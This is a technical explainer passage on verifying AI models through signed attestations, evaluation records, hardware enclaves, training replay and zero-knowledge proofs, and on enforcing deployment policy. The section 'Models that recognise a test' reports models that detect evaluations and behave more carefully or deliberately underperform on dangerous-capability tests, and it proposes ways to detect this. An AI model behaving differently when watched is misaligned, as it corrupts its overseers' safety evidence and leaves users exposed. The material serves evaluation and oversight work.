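The statement needs the following fields, shown here with made-up values:

- Model digest: `4be1...90c7`.
- Test-set version: the digest `d6b0...48f3`. A name is not enough. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran one public benchmark using its official recipe and got a different selection of examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.
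- Test program version: the container image `5c77...e1a9`, including the grading program. The score of one older model, LLaMA 65B, on the multiple-choice test MMLU was 63.7 with one test program and 48.8 with another.
- Prompts and sampling settings: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation), the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing words), the maximum answer length and the software that ran the model.
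- Number of items: 1,000, of which the model failed 20.
- Score and uncertainty: 2%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1% and the method used to calculate it.
- Evaluator: the team's own test system, which belongs to the model's producer.
- Date of the run: 6 November 2026.

The team should add the digest of the answer file, so that an auditor who receives the file can recount the failures. Saved answers also make it possible to find faults that the score doesn't show. In one set of official results that Batzner and colleagues checked, some models had scored zero because their recorded answers were empty. The same models gave real answers when rerun, though their scores were still low.

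### Formats for evaluation results

The in-toto project has a predicate for test results, which documentation from the security company Xygeni lists as version 0.1. It has six fields: an overall result, the configuration, a web address, and separate lists of the tests that passed, produced warnings or failed. This format suits ordinary software, where a release usually has to pass every test. For the team's model, an overall result of "passed" would mean only that the model met the evaluator's threshold, which may not be the customer's.

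Two recent formats are designed for AI evaluations. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database that held results for 22,235 models in May 2026. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a small file that people can add to a model's page. The company still calls this feature a work in progress.

| Field | in-toto test result | Every Eval Ever | Hugging Face result file |
|---|---|---|---|
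| Model digest | Yes, as the statement's subject | No, uses the model's name | No, the file sits beside the model |
| Test-set version | Can go in the configuration | Source required, version optional | Optional |
| Test program version | Can go in the configuration | Required | No field |
| Prompts and sampling settings | Can go in the configuration | Optional | Free-text notes |
| Number of items | By counting the lists of tests | Optional | No field |
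| Score | No field | Required | Required |
| Uncertainty | No field | Optional | No field |
| Evaluator | From the signature | Source and relationship to the developer | Optional |
| Date of the run | No field | Optional | Optional |

Every Eval Ever has the best set of fields for describing a test, but its records are unsigned and refer to models by name. The team can put an Every Eval Ever record in the predicate of an in-toto statement. The statement's subject would supply the model's missing digest, and the envelope would supply the signature. The team would also have to treat the optional fields as required. Custom predicates are normal practice. For example, JFrog's *Evidence Predicate* shows one that records 76 passed tests, 9 failed tests and 6 with another outcome.

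Hugging Face's file can include a token as proof of how the test ran. If the token is valid, the site displays a "verified" badge, which means the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service using Inspect AI, an open-source test program. The check mark on EvalEval, a site that collects results, is less informative because it shows only that the numbers came from a particular organisation's account. Neither mark identifies the model's weights by digest.

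Most published results leave some of these fields empty, whatever the format. Across 31 reporting formats, Batzner and colleagues found that an average of 30% of records included the number of items and 23% included the temperature. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developer's records contained none of the basic settings and the outsider's contained an average of 16.6%.

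### Why the record needs the counts

One of the team's customers will accept a model only if it fails at most 3% of safety items. The fine-tuned model failed 20 of 1,000, or 2%, so it appears to pass.

But the 1,000 items are a sample of all the harmful requests that people might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. A 95% interval allows for this. Its method produces a range that contains the underlying failure rate in about 95% of samples. For a failure rate *p* on *n* items, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

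(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. If the customer's rule applies to the upper limit, the model fails. A record containing only "2%" would not let the customer apply that rule, because the interval depends on the number of items:

| Failures | Items | Score | 95% interval | Upper limit at most 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
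| 4 | 200 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% | No |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% | No |
| 40 | 2,000 | 2% | 1.5% to 2.7% | Yes |
| 200 | 10,000 | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% | Yes |

The choice of method can also decide the outcome. The simplest textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1−p)/n), gives 1.1% to 2.9% for the same 20 failures, so the model would pass. This formula is less reliable when failures are rare. If the record contains the counts, the customer can calculate the interval using its own preferred method.

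Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Suppose the test set is really 100 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model treats all ten wordings alike. The result is then closer to 2 failures out of 100, with a Wilson interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. The record should show which items are variants of each other, or include the digest of a file that lists them.

A single disputed grade could also change the decision, because with 19 failures instead of 20, the upper limit would be 2.9% and the model would pass. The customer and the team should agree on the rule, the interval method and the grading instructions before the test. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* similarly recommends, for engineering in general, freezing the acceptance criteria before checking begins so that nobody can relax them in response to the result.

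### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. An entry for Maverick reached second place, with a score of 1417, on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. According to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, thevergetoday.pages.dev's copy of an article from The Verge, Meta acknowledged in fine print that the entry was an "experimental chat version" and not the model it had released.

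LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder (2025).

LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post of 11 April that put it in 32nd place. Its rank could change after that day as votes arrived and new models joined the leaderboard.

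If LMArena had issued the first result as an attestation, its subject would have been the digest of the experimental weights. Anyone who downloaded Maverick would have computed a different digest, and a verifier would have found no leaderboard score for the downloaded files. People could have noticed this on the day of release, even if they had overlooked the word "Experimental" in the entry's full name. The mismatch would not have shown how the two versions differed or which was better, so someone would still have had to test the released one.

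A leaderboard's operators can compute a model's digest only if they have the weights. If the producer runs the model on its own servers and the operators only send prompts, they have to trust the digest the producer reports. For open-weight models, the operators can refuse such entries and run the public files themselves. For closed models, they would need something like an evaluation inside protected hardware.

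In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If each score had come with a digest of the model's weights, readers could have checked whether all the scores came from the same weights.

### When the signed score is accurate but misleading

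Even a correctly calculated and signed score may be a poor guide to the model that customers will use.

**Test items in the training data.** A model's training data may include test items. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 safety items were in the base model's training data and the fine-tuned model passed all 200. The 20 failures would then all come from the other 800 items, a failure rate of 2.5% with an interval of 1.6% to 3.8%. The team can search its own fine-tuning dataset for test items, but it cannot search the base producer's data. The best remedy is to use items written after the base model's release, or items that an outside evaluator keeps private. The evaluator can publish the digest of a private test set to show that it used the same set for every model. Customers cannot see the private questions to judge their quality, so they have to trust the evaluator more. The set stays private only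 if the evaluator runs the model on its own machines, because a producer that hosts the model can record the prompts.

A producer can report selectively by running a test many times and signing only the best result. The signed statement would still be accurate. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 3% has about a 2% chance of failing 19 or fewer items in a sample of 1,000 and so passing the customer's rule. If the producer tries 20 separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about a third.

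The test system can make unpublished runs visible by signing an entry in a transparency log before each run starts and another when it ends. Readers can then see which runs have no published result. The first entry should include the planned number of items, since a producer could otherwise keep adding items until the score looked good. The log does not reveal practice runs on another machine, which only an evaluator that keeps the test private can prevent. Such registration is almost unknown at present. Reuel and colleagues found no benchmark in their collection with a link to a plan registered in advance.

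Hugging Face lets anyone submit a score for a model, which should make unfavourable results easier to find. But according to Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, the model's authors can close a submission and hide the result. A customer should not let a good result cancel out a bad one. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* recommends rejecting a claim if any of its supporting evidence shows a failure, even if another test passed.

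The team's test system and training system have different keys, but the same managers control both, so the evaluation is not independent of the producer. An outside firm may be little more independent if the producer pays for the test, chooses the questions and can stop publication. Having a second AI model review the results does not make the evaluation independent if the producer runs that model. The statement should disclose who paid, who chose the test and who could veto publication. Every Eval Ever has a field for whether the evaluator is the developer or a third party, but the person submitting the record fills it in. The customer needs its own list of evaluators it considers independent. For important decisions, it can require results from two of them or rerun part of the test.

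Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. In 94 of 181 groups where several organisations had used the same metric, the results differed by more than 5%. A customer should therefore read little into a single score, although these differences do not show that anyone was dishonest, because settings often differed and the 5% threshold made no allowance for chance.

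A test of the weights alone does not cover the whole service that the team's customers will use, which combines the compressed model with a system prompt and filters. A filter may block answers that the weights alone would get wrong, and a system prompt may cause failures that did not occur in the test. Tools also affect results. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs that let a model carry out tasks as an agent, and the program that raised accuracy with one version of Claude lowered it with another.

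The team should test the service as customers will receive it and attest that result separately. The attestation's subject should be a single manifest that covers the compressed weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. If the team listed each part as a separate subject, a verifier that matched only the weights could apply the score to a service that uses the same weights with a different prompt. After changing any part, the team would have to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies.

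### Models that recognise a test

System cards from 2026, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, report that some models recognise when they are being tested. Such a model may answer more carefully than it would for a real user, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its signed score is still an accurate record of its answers but weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 safety items, so its signed failure rate is 2%. If it recognized 600 of the items as tests and failed none of them, it failed 5% of the other 400. Users would see a failure rate of about 5% if their requests resemble those 400 items.

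None of the earlier remedies corrects this. More items of the same kind would narrow the interval around the same misleading figure, and an independent evaluator who reran the test would probably get the same result. Keeping the questions private helps against memorised answers, but a model can still recognise that a new question is artificial.

An evaluator can make the test harder to recognise by taking requests from real conversations, removing personal details, and running them through the ordinary service. It can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and report failure counts separately for items with and without them. Reuel and colleagues include contamination, gaming and awareness among the subjects that an evaluation report should cover. A low count of remarks about testing gives only limited reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without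 mentioning it. The team should therefore compare the signed failure rate with the rate observed after deployment, and investigate if the rate after deployment is clearly higher.

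## Backing a claim with hardware or mathematical proof

A signed training record or test score is only as reliable as its signer, who may lie or may sign in good faith on a machine that an intruder controls. If the team hires an outside provider for fine-tuning, the provider could skip half the training steps to save money, sign a record of the full run, and deliver weights that look plausible. The team's customers similarly have to trust what the team signs.

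There are three ways to depend less on the signer:

- A processor signs a statement about the code it ran. The consumer then has to trust the processor's manufacturer.
- An auditor repeats some of the work and compares the results. The auditor has to see the data, and the arithmetic has to come out the same every time.
- The producer supplies a mathematical proof that it did the computation correctly. The data stay secret, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the work itself.

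In each case, someone still has to judge whether the code and data were any good.

### How a processor vouches for a run

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's operator. It encrypts its memory, so an administrator who copies that memory cannot read it. Early versions, such as Intel SGX, protected a single process and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which leaves more room for a model.

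If the provider fine-tunes the model in a TEE, hardware attestation could work as follows:

1. The team and the provider agree on a system image that contains the operating system, training software and script. Both compute the digest that the image should have.
2. When the environment starts, the processor computes digests of its firmware and of the image it loads. These digests are called measurements.
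3. The program inside creates a new key pair. The processor signs a statement containing the measurements and the new public key, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The team's verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurements with the expected values. If the provider has changed one line of the script, they will not match.
5. The team encrypts its dataset so that only the program holding the new private key can read it.
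6. The program computes the digests of its inputs, trains the model, and computes the digest of the finished weights. The processor signs a second statement containing the measurements and all these digests.

The second statement ties the weights to the run, so the provider cannot substitute other weights afterwards. The team can store this statement with the training record as evidence. The verifier should send a fresh random number for the processor to include. Otherwise, the provider could present a statement from an old run. The same check can restrict encrypted weights to approved machines at deployment.

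Measurements identify the code but do not show that it is sound, so someone still has to read the script and check that it records everything it loads.

### Intel's Atlas

Atlas, a framework from Intel Labs with no connection to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, extends this method to a model's whole history. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe it in *Atlas*. They assume that any cloud provider, model hub or producer in the chain may cheat. The framework has these components:

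- An attestation client runs beside each stage, such as data preparation or training. It hashes every artifact that goes in or comes out, monitors the run, and signs a record of it with a key created in the TEE.
- Each record contains the digests of the records for its inputs, which links the stages into a chain.
- A transparency log stores the records, along with "golden values", the known good digests of artifacts and software.
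- A verification service checks an artifact's signature and digest, then the hardware attestation for the run that produced it, then its history as far back as the consumer's policy requires.

The prototype runs its pipelines on Kubeflow, keeps its records in C2PA manifests, stores the manifests in an extended version of Sigstore's log, and uses Intel TDX for the trusted execution environment (TEE).

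Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller tested Atlas on two fine-tuning pipelines, one for BERT, a small language model from 2018, and one for the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The BGE pipeline used base models with about 2 billion weights on Intel Xeon processors. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mainly from writing manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

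Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller call these results preliminary and give no absolute times, so the 8% is only a rough guide. They also say hardware attestation for GPUs is still difficult, which makes the figure weak evidence about the team's run on eight GPUs. They do cite another group that ran Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs with less than 10% overhead.

Golden values are most useful for inputs and software. Nobody can predict the digest of newly trained weights, so the log can only record what the training run produced. Atlas also assumes that whoever operates the log keeps the golden values accurate. The prototype's client tracks each run through Kubeflow's own records, so it probably misses the same things as other logging.

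### Testing a model without seeing it

Hardware attestation can also settle a common dispute over evaluation, in which a producer may not want to give an evaluator its weights and the evaluator may not want to show the producer its questions. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both sides send their files to a trusted execution environment (TEE).

The producer and evaluator each check the hardware attestation, then encrypt their files for the attested program. The program runs the test in a sandbox so malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the signing. It publishes only a signed statement containing the overall score and the digests of the weights, test code and test set. The evaluator therefore no longer has to trust the producer about which weights were tested.

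Schnabl and colleagues add steps before and after the test. Before the test, a TEE can compress the model and attest that the compressed file came from the original weights. The team's customers could then accept the 4 GB file without repeating the compression. After the test, a TEE can serve the model and attach a statement to each answer that links the answer to the tested weights and their score.

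The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. This model is about the same size as the team's compressed one. Nitro Enclaves had no GPU, so the model ran on four CPU cores. Schnabl and colleagues tested it on general knowledge, summarising and toxic output, using 500 prompts for each. They compared the results with those from the same compressed model outside the enclave and from an uncompressed copy on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

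| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the test in the enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as on the same number of ordinary cores, partly because it required renting a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU, and the rest of that gap comes from using a processor instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the total at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with the processor outside the enclave.

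If each of the team's 1,000 safety prompts takes 300 tokens, the test would cost about $17 and take 45 hours in the enclave, compared with 36 cents and 25 minutes on the GPU. The time is a bigger obstacle than the money. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that have a protected mode, such as NVIDIA's H100, but they did not test one. They noted that this mode did not yet work across several GPUs, which would rule out the largest models.

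### Physical attacks

In 2025 researchers published several attacks on TEEs, all requiring physical access to the server. One group altered a memory module so that two addresses led to the same memory. Others put a device between the processor and its memory. In the worst cases, the researchers extracted keys used for hardware attestation, which would let an attacker forge attestations for code that never ran.

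AMD released firmware updates to defend against the altered memory module. In response to the attacks on the memory connection, Intel and AMD said their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. Atlas does not cover physical attacks either.

That answer is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose operator has no interest in the result. It is less reassuring when a producer attests to a run on its own servers, because the producer has both a reason to lie and physical access to the hardware. Consumers should therefore ask where the machine was and who could open it. With Nitro, Amazon both runs the servers and signs the attestations, so the consumer has to trust Amazon for both.

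Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on TEEs from different manufacturers, so that consumers can choose which to trust. This makes a score harder to fake, but an attacker could then steal the weights or questions by breaking any one of the TEEs.

### Repeating part of the training

An auditor can rerun some of the training instead of trusting a processor's signature. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves regular checkpoints. A verifier reruns the intervals between checkpoints in which the model changed most, then compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Because training rarely repeats exactly, the verifier has to allow for small differences.

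Fang and colleagues (2023) critique the method in *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *ReplayAudit* that a trainer can exploit the tolerance by making small changes that stay within it but add up over many steps. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) object in *OPEN-1B* that a verifier that repeats only some of the intervals may miss a backdoor, because a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant one.

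Later work has tried to make training exactly repeatable, so that the verifier needs no tolerance. The main obstacle is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPUs divide them differently, so the same sum can give different results.

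Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, wrote a library of operations that always adds in the same order and follows the same rounding rules on every device. It computes each random number from a seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how many units share the work. They also kept the training data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. They used these methods to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and the result should match to the last bit.

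The run took 80,957 steps and almost 28 days on 48 H100 GPUs. At the same speed per GPU, a single H100 would need about 22 minutes for a typical step and over three and a half years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. An altered step could remain unchecked until the volunteers have covered every step. The method also requires public training data, so it would not suit the team's private dataset.

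Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for outsourced fine-tuning, where the client already has the data. The provider records the loss (the model's error on the training examples) and the size of the update at every step, and saves regular checkpoints. It then publishes a digest that commits it to these records and checkpoints. The auditor picks random steps to check only after the digest is published, so the provider cannot tailor its records to those steps. For each step, the auditor loads the previous checkpoint, repeats the training up to that step, and requires an exact match.

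In one test, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model for 100 steps and planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked, and then rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update of zero and the true value was about 0.085. The audit had taken 145 seconds by then, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Those eight checks meant repeating 34 steps, because the auditor also had to repeat the steps between each checked step and the checkpoint before it.

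Sampling works well against a provider that cheats often. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N−k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. Repeating the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step improves the odds. In one of Xia and colleagues' calculations, with a checkpoint every five steps, the chance of covering at least one of five false steps rose from 23% to 55%. But a rare change is as hard to catch here as in spot checks of a compressed file. For a 95% chance of picking a single false step directly, an auditor would have to pick 190 of the 200.

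Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching false steps by more often checking steps with unusual losses or update sizes. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate at some steps, this cut the audit time for a 1.5-billion-weight model by 49% or 67%, depending on the number of altered steps. When the provider had skipped updates, the records looked normal and the audit took 38% longer. The savings would also probably be smaller in practice, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing which steps were false.

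Exact replay worked for all 2,100 steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but only on the same type of GPU with the same software. The settings for repeatable training and the record-keeping together slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%. A successful audit does not show that the data were harmless, since a run on poisoned data can be repeated exactly.

### Proof without disclosure

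A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a friend wants to prove that they differ. The holder hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and then asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who sees the colours is always right, while one who is bluffing is right half the time. The chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is less than one in a million, and the holder still does not know which ball is red.

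Proofs about models also use random questions. The producer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the secret weights and data without revealing them. The producer then writes the computation as a list of equations and encodes the intermediate results as polynomials. If any result is wrong, the polynomials fail to match at almost every point, so a check at one random point is very likely to expose the error. Random masking prevents the check from revealing the secrets. The random point usually comes from a hash function instead of a live verifier, so the producer can create the proof once and anyone can check it later.

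Such proofs are hard to apply to training. They work with whole numbers, so the producer has to convert the weights and replace some functions with approximations or lookup tables. Each training step also needs equations for the model's answer, the correction to the weights and the optimiser. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 2024 system took about 15 minutes to prove a single step for an image model with 10 million weights.

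Systems for language models save work by proving the training of adapters only, with the base weights frozen. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, aim to prove that:

- the run started from a public base model with a stated digest;
- every example came from a dataset that the trainer had committed to beforehand;
- every update followed the declared optimiser and settings, within a stated margin for approximation;
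- the run stayed within declared quotas, such as a limit on medical examples.

Their system proves each step separately and then combines the proofs into one. They report that proving each step takes 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. The final proof is 4 to 6 MB, depending on the proof system, and a laptop checks it in under 0.2 seconds. The approximations made the fine-tuned model slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

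Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or give its number of weights, so nobody can use these times to estimate how long an 8-billion-weight model would take. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes about 3,100 steps, but they say the proofs for one pass cover 10,000. Their paper is more useful as a list of what a proof of fine-tuning should cover than as evidence of how long one takes.

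Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report timings for zkLoRA, later renamed VeriLoRA, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving one training step on a single example took between 122 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B and 249 seconds for OPT-13B on one A100 GPU. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking a proof took less than 4 seconds. If every step took as long, one pass through 10,000 examples would take about a month for the 3-billion-weight model and three months for OPT-13B. The team could not use either system for its existing fine-tune, which changed all the weights.

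Liang and colleagues (October 2026) get faster results by proving something easier. In zkLLMPoT, the producer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the producer proves how well the committed model predicts it. The producer cannot adapt the model to the test after seeing it, and the computation required does not depend on the length of training. Despite its name, zkLLMPoT does not prove how a model was trained, so in the terms used for attestations, it supports a property claim but not a provenance claim.

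For a 512-token text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The producer must also commit to the weights once per model, which would take about half an hour for a model with 13 billion weights. Liang and colleagues calculated the proving times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic numbers, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer.

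The proof covers a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so a consumer would need evidence linking that copy to the files in the signed manifest. Because the auditor supplies the text, the method can measure how likely a model is to give a particular refusal but does not cover the team's safety test, in which the model writes its own answers and a program grades them.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in a chip maker or an auditor, but they depend on cryptography and on equations that describe the computation correctly. Liao's and Liang's systems both rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. The proofs cannot establish facts about the outside world. If the trainer labels a pirated book as licensed, a proof that the run used only licensed examples will pass.

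For the team's full fine-tune, a TEE in someone else's data centre is the most promising option if the protected mode supports enough GPUs. Otherwise, the team can use repeatable settings and keep its checkpoints and data order, so that an auditor who is allowed to see the private dataset can repeat the run. A run that lasts a day or two is short enough to repeat in full, which avoids the weakness of checking only a sample of the steps.

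| Method | Source | What the consumer still has to trust | Cost | Largest model shown | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation of training | Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller | The chip maker, the machine's physical security, the training code and the log | Under 8% more training time (preliminary) | About 2 billion weights | Outsourced training on private data |
| Hardware attestation of a test | Schnabl and colleagues | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and the test code | About 48 times the cost of a GPU | 8 billion weights, at four bits each | Tests that keep both weights and questions private |
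| Public replay | Donaghy and colleagues | That auditors cover every step | About 22 minutes on one H100 for a typical step | 1.61 billion weights | Models with fully public training data |
| Sampled replay | Xia and colleagues | The auditor's discretion, and that the sample includes a false step | 13% to 50% more training time for a 7-billion-weight model, plus the audit | 7 billion weights audited, 14 billion replayed | Catching a provider that often cuts corners |
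| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | Liao and colleagues | The cryptography and the equations | 5 to 13 minutes per example | 13 billion weights | Very short runs on secret data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training with data quotas | Akgül and colleagues | The cryptography, the equations and the labels on the data | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Not stated | Proving limits on the data, if others confirm the cost |
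| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Liang and colleagues | The cryptography, the equations and the link to the released files | 131 seconds per 512-token text, plus a one-off commitment | 13 billion weights, estimated from separate operations | Fresh tests of secret weights |

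## Writing a policy and enforcing it at deployment

Attestations protect the team only if some program blocks any model that lacks the right ones. The team therefore has to write down which evidence it requires and make sure every model goes through the check before it reaches a customer.

### How a verifier reaches a decision

When someone asks to deploy a model, the verifier works through five steps:

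1. It computes the digests of the model's files and finds the attestations about them, which may be beside the model, in a registry or in the team's archive. It then follows the digests in those attestations back to earlier artifacts, such as the uncompressed weights and the base model.
2. It checks the signature on each attestation and discards any that fail.
3. It looks up each signer in a list of who may make which kinds of claim.
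4. It compares the contents of the remaining attestations with the policy's rules.
5. It accepts the model, rejects it or refers it to a person, and records the reason.

Step 3 is easy to leave out. The team trusts its training cluster to record which dataset a run used, so the cluster's key is on the list of trusted keys. If the verifier checks only whether a key is on that list, someone who takes over the cluster can also sign a perfect safety score, and the verifier will accept it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* recommends giving each source of evidence a profile of the properties it can establish, and rejecting any item presented as evidence of a property outside that profile. For example, a unit test then cannot count as a manager's approval, whatever its record contains.

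CoSAI advises consumers to decide whose claims they trust before they check any signature. An engineer who starts with the signatures on a downloaded model will be tempted to approve whoever signed it.

A policy should refer cases that its rules can't settle, such as an unfamiliar licence, to a person. The model should not run before that person decides. The record of each decision should include the digests of the model and the policy, the evidence that the verifier accepted or rejected, and any exceptions. If a rule later turns out to be too weak, the team can use these records to find every model that passed it.

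### Six rules for the team's model

The team is ready to deploy, and its release system has written a manifest that covers the compressed weights, the system prompt, the filters and the serving software. The manifest's root digest, invented for this example, is `c9f4...3a18`. The table gives the team's policy and the result of the first check.

| Rule | Requirement | Result on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
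| 1. Signers | The release system signs the manifest and bill of materials, the compression server signs the conversion record, the training cluster signs the training record, and the test system signs test results | Pass |
| 2. File formats | The weights are in GGUF format, and the folder contains no pickle files | Pass |
| 3. Inputs | The training record lists only base models and datasets whose digests the team has approved | Pass: base model `a73f...21de`, dataset `0c58...f6b2` |
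| 4. Evaluation | A safety test of exactly these files puts the upper limit of the failure rate at 3% or less | Fail: no test result for `c9f4...3a18` |
| 5. Licence | The bill of materials gives an approved licence for every outside model and dataset | Pass: Apache 2.0 |
| 6. Age | The safety test is at most 90 days old | Fail: no test to date |

For rule 3, the verifier takes the digest of the weights from the manifest and finds the matching conversion record. That record leads to the fine-tuned weights, `4be1...90c7`, and their training record leads to the base model and dataset. If the conversion record were missing, the verifier could not connect the compressed file to anything the team had approved.

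The age limit applies only to the test because people find new ways to get harmful answers out of a model, and an old test does not include them. A training record describes a past event, so it does not become less accurate with age.

The verifier rejects the model because the team tested only the uncompressed weights. Applying the old score to the compressed file would not help, because that score's upper limit was 3.1%, which is too high under the rule. The team should not relax the rule after seeing the result.

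Instead, the team tests the complete service. It decides in advance to use 2,000 new items, because a model with a failure rate near 2% is unlikely to pass a test of only 1,000. The service fails 44 items, a rate of 2.2% (95% interval 1.6% to 2.9%). The test system signs the result with `c9f4...3a18` as the subject, and on 11 November the verifier accepts the model under all six rules.

### Rules that a program can apply

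A verifier needs these rules in a form it can run. In-toto has long had formats for evidence, but *Harnessing in-toto Attestations for Security and Compliance with Next-Gen Policies* (Melara and Kuppusamy, 2025) reports that consumers and auditors still struggle to write intuitive policies for it. In July, SLSA (2025) asked for worked examples that cover a whole supply chain, from source code to user.

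One answer is a guest post that demonstrates in-toto policies on a JavaScript package. It is on a preview copy of SLSA's website, but SLSA's blog feed of March 2026 does not list it. Like the original in-toto layout, an in-toto policy covers the steps of a process, their inputs and outputs, and who may sign for each. It also specifies the type of attestation to expect. For the team's compression step, part of the policy might look like this:

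```
- name: "compression"
  expectedMaterials:
    - "MATCH weights-* WITH PRODUCTS FROM training"
    - "ALLOW calibration.dat"
    - "DISALLOW *"
  expectedProducts:
    - "CREATE team-8b-q4.gguf"
    - "DISALLOW *"
```

The `MATCH` line requires the weights that enter compression to be the weights that left training. The first `DISALLOW` line rejects every other input, so the team has to allow the calibration file by name.

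The verifier first fills in any parameters, such as a version number, so that one policy can serve several projects. If the policy has expired, the verifier then returns a failure without checking anything else. Otherwise it takes the steps in order and checks the signatures, the inputs and outputs, and the contents of each attestation.

The demonstration uses synthetic attestations, and one of them shows how easily a policy can omit a rule. The source-code attestation has a verification date of 12 April 1985, evidently a placeholder, yet it passes the policy. The policy's only rule about this attestation's contents tests the name of the program that checked the source. Neither the policy nor the verifier's log contains a rule about the date, the security level or whether the check succeeded, so a source check marked "FAILED" would apparently have passed too.

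The other answer, which SLSA (2025) published as a guest post on 21 October 2025, uses a policy program called AMPEL. It follows the release of Fritoto, a joke program that attests whether software was built on a Friday. AMPEL stops the release at four points if the evidence falls short:

- Before anything else, it checks that the source code comes from a repository with the required protections.
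- It checks that the image containing the compiler comes from the expected supplier's build system.
- Before the build, it checks that a bill of materials exists, that all tests passed and that no exploitable vulnerabilities remain.
- Before publication, it checks each finished program together with the source and compiler behind it.

The last check has to combine attestations about different artifacts. AMPEL reads the program's provenance, extracts the digest of the source version, and fetches the attestations about that source. The team's verifier would likewise read the compressed weights' provenance, extract the base model's digest, and fetch the attestations about that model.

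### Passing the decision on

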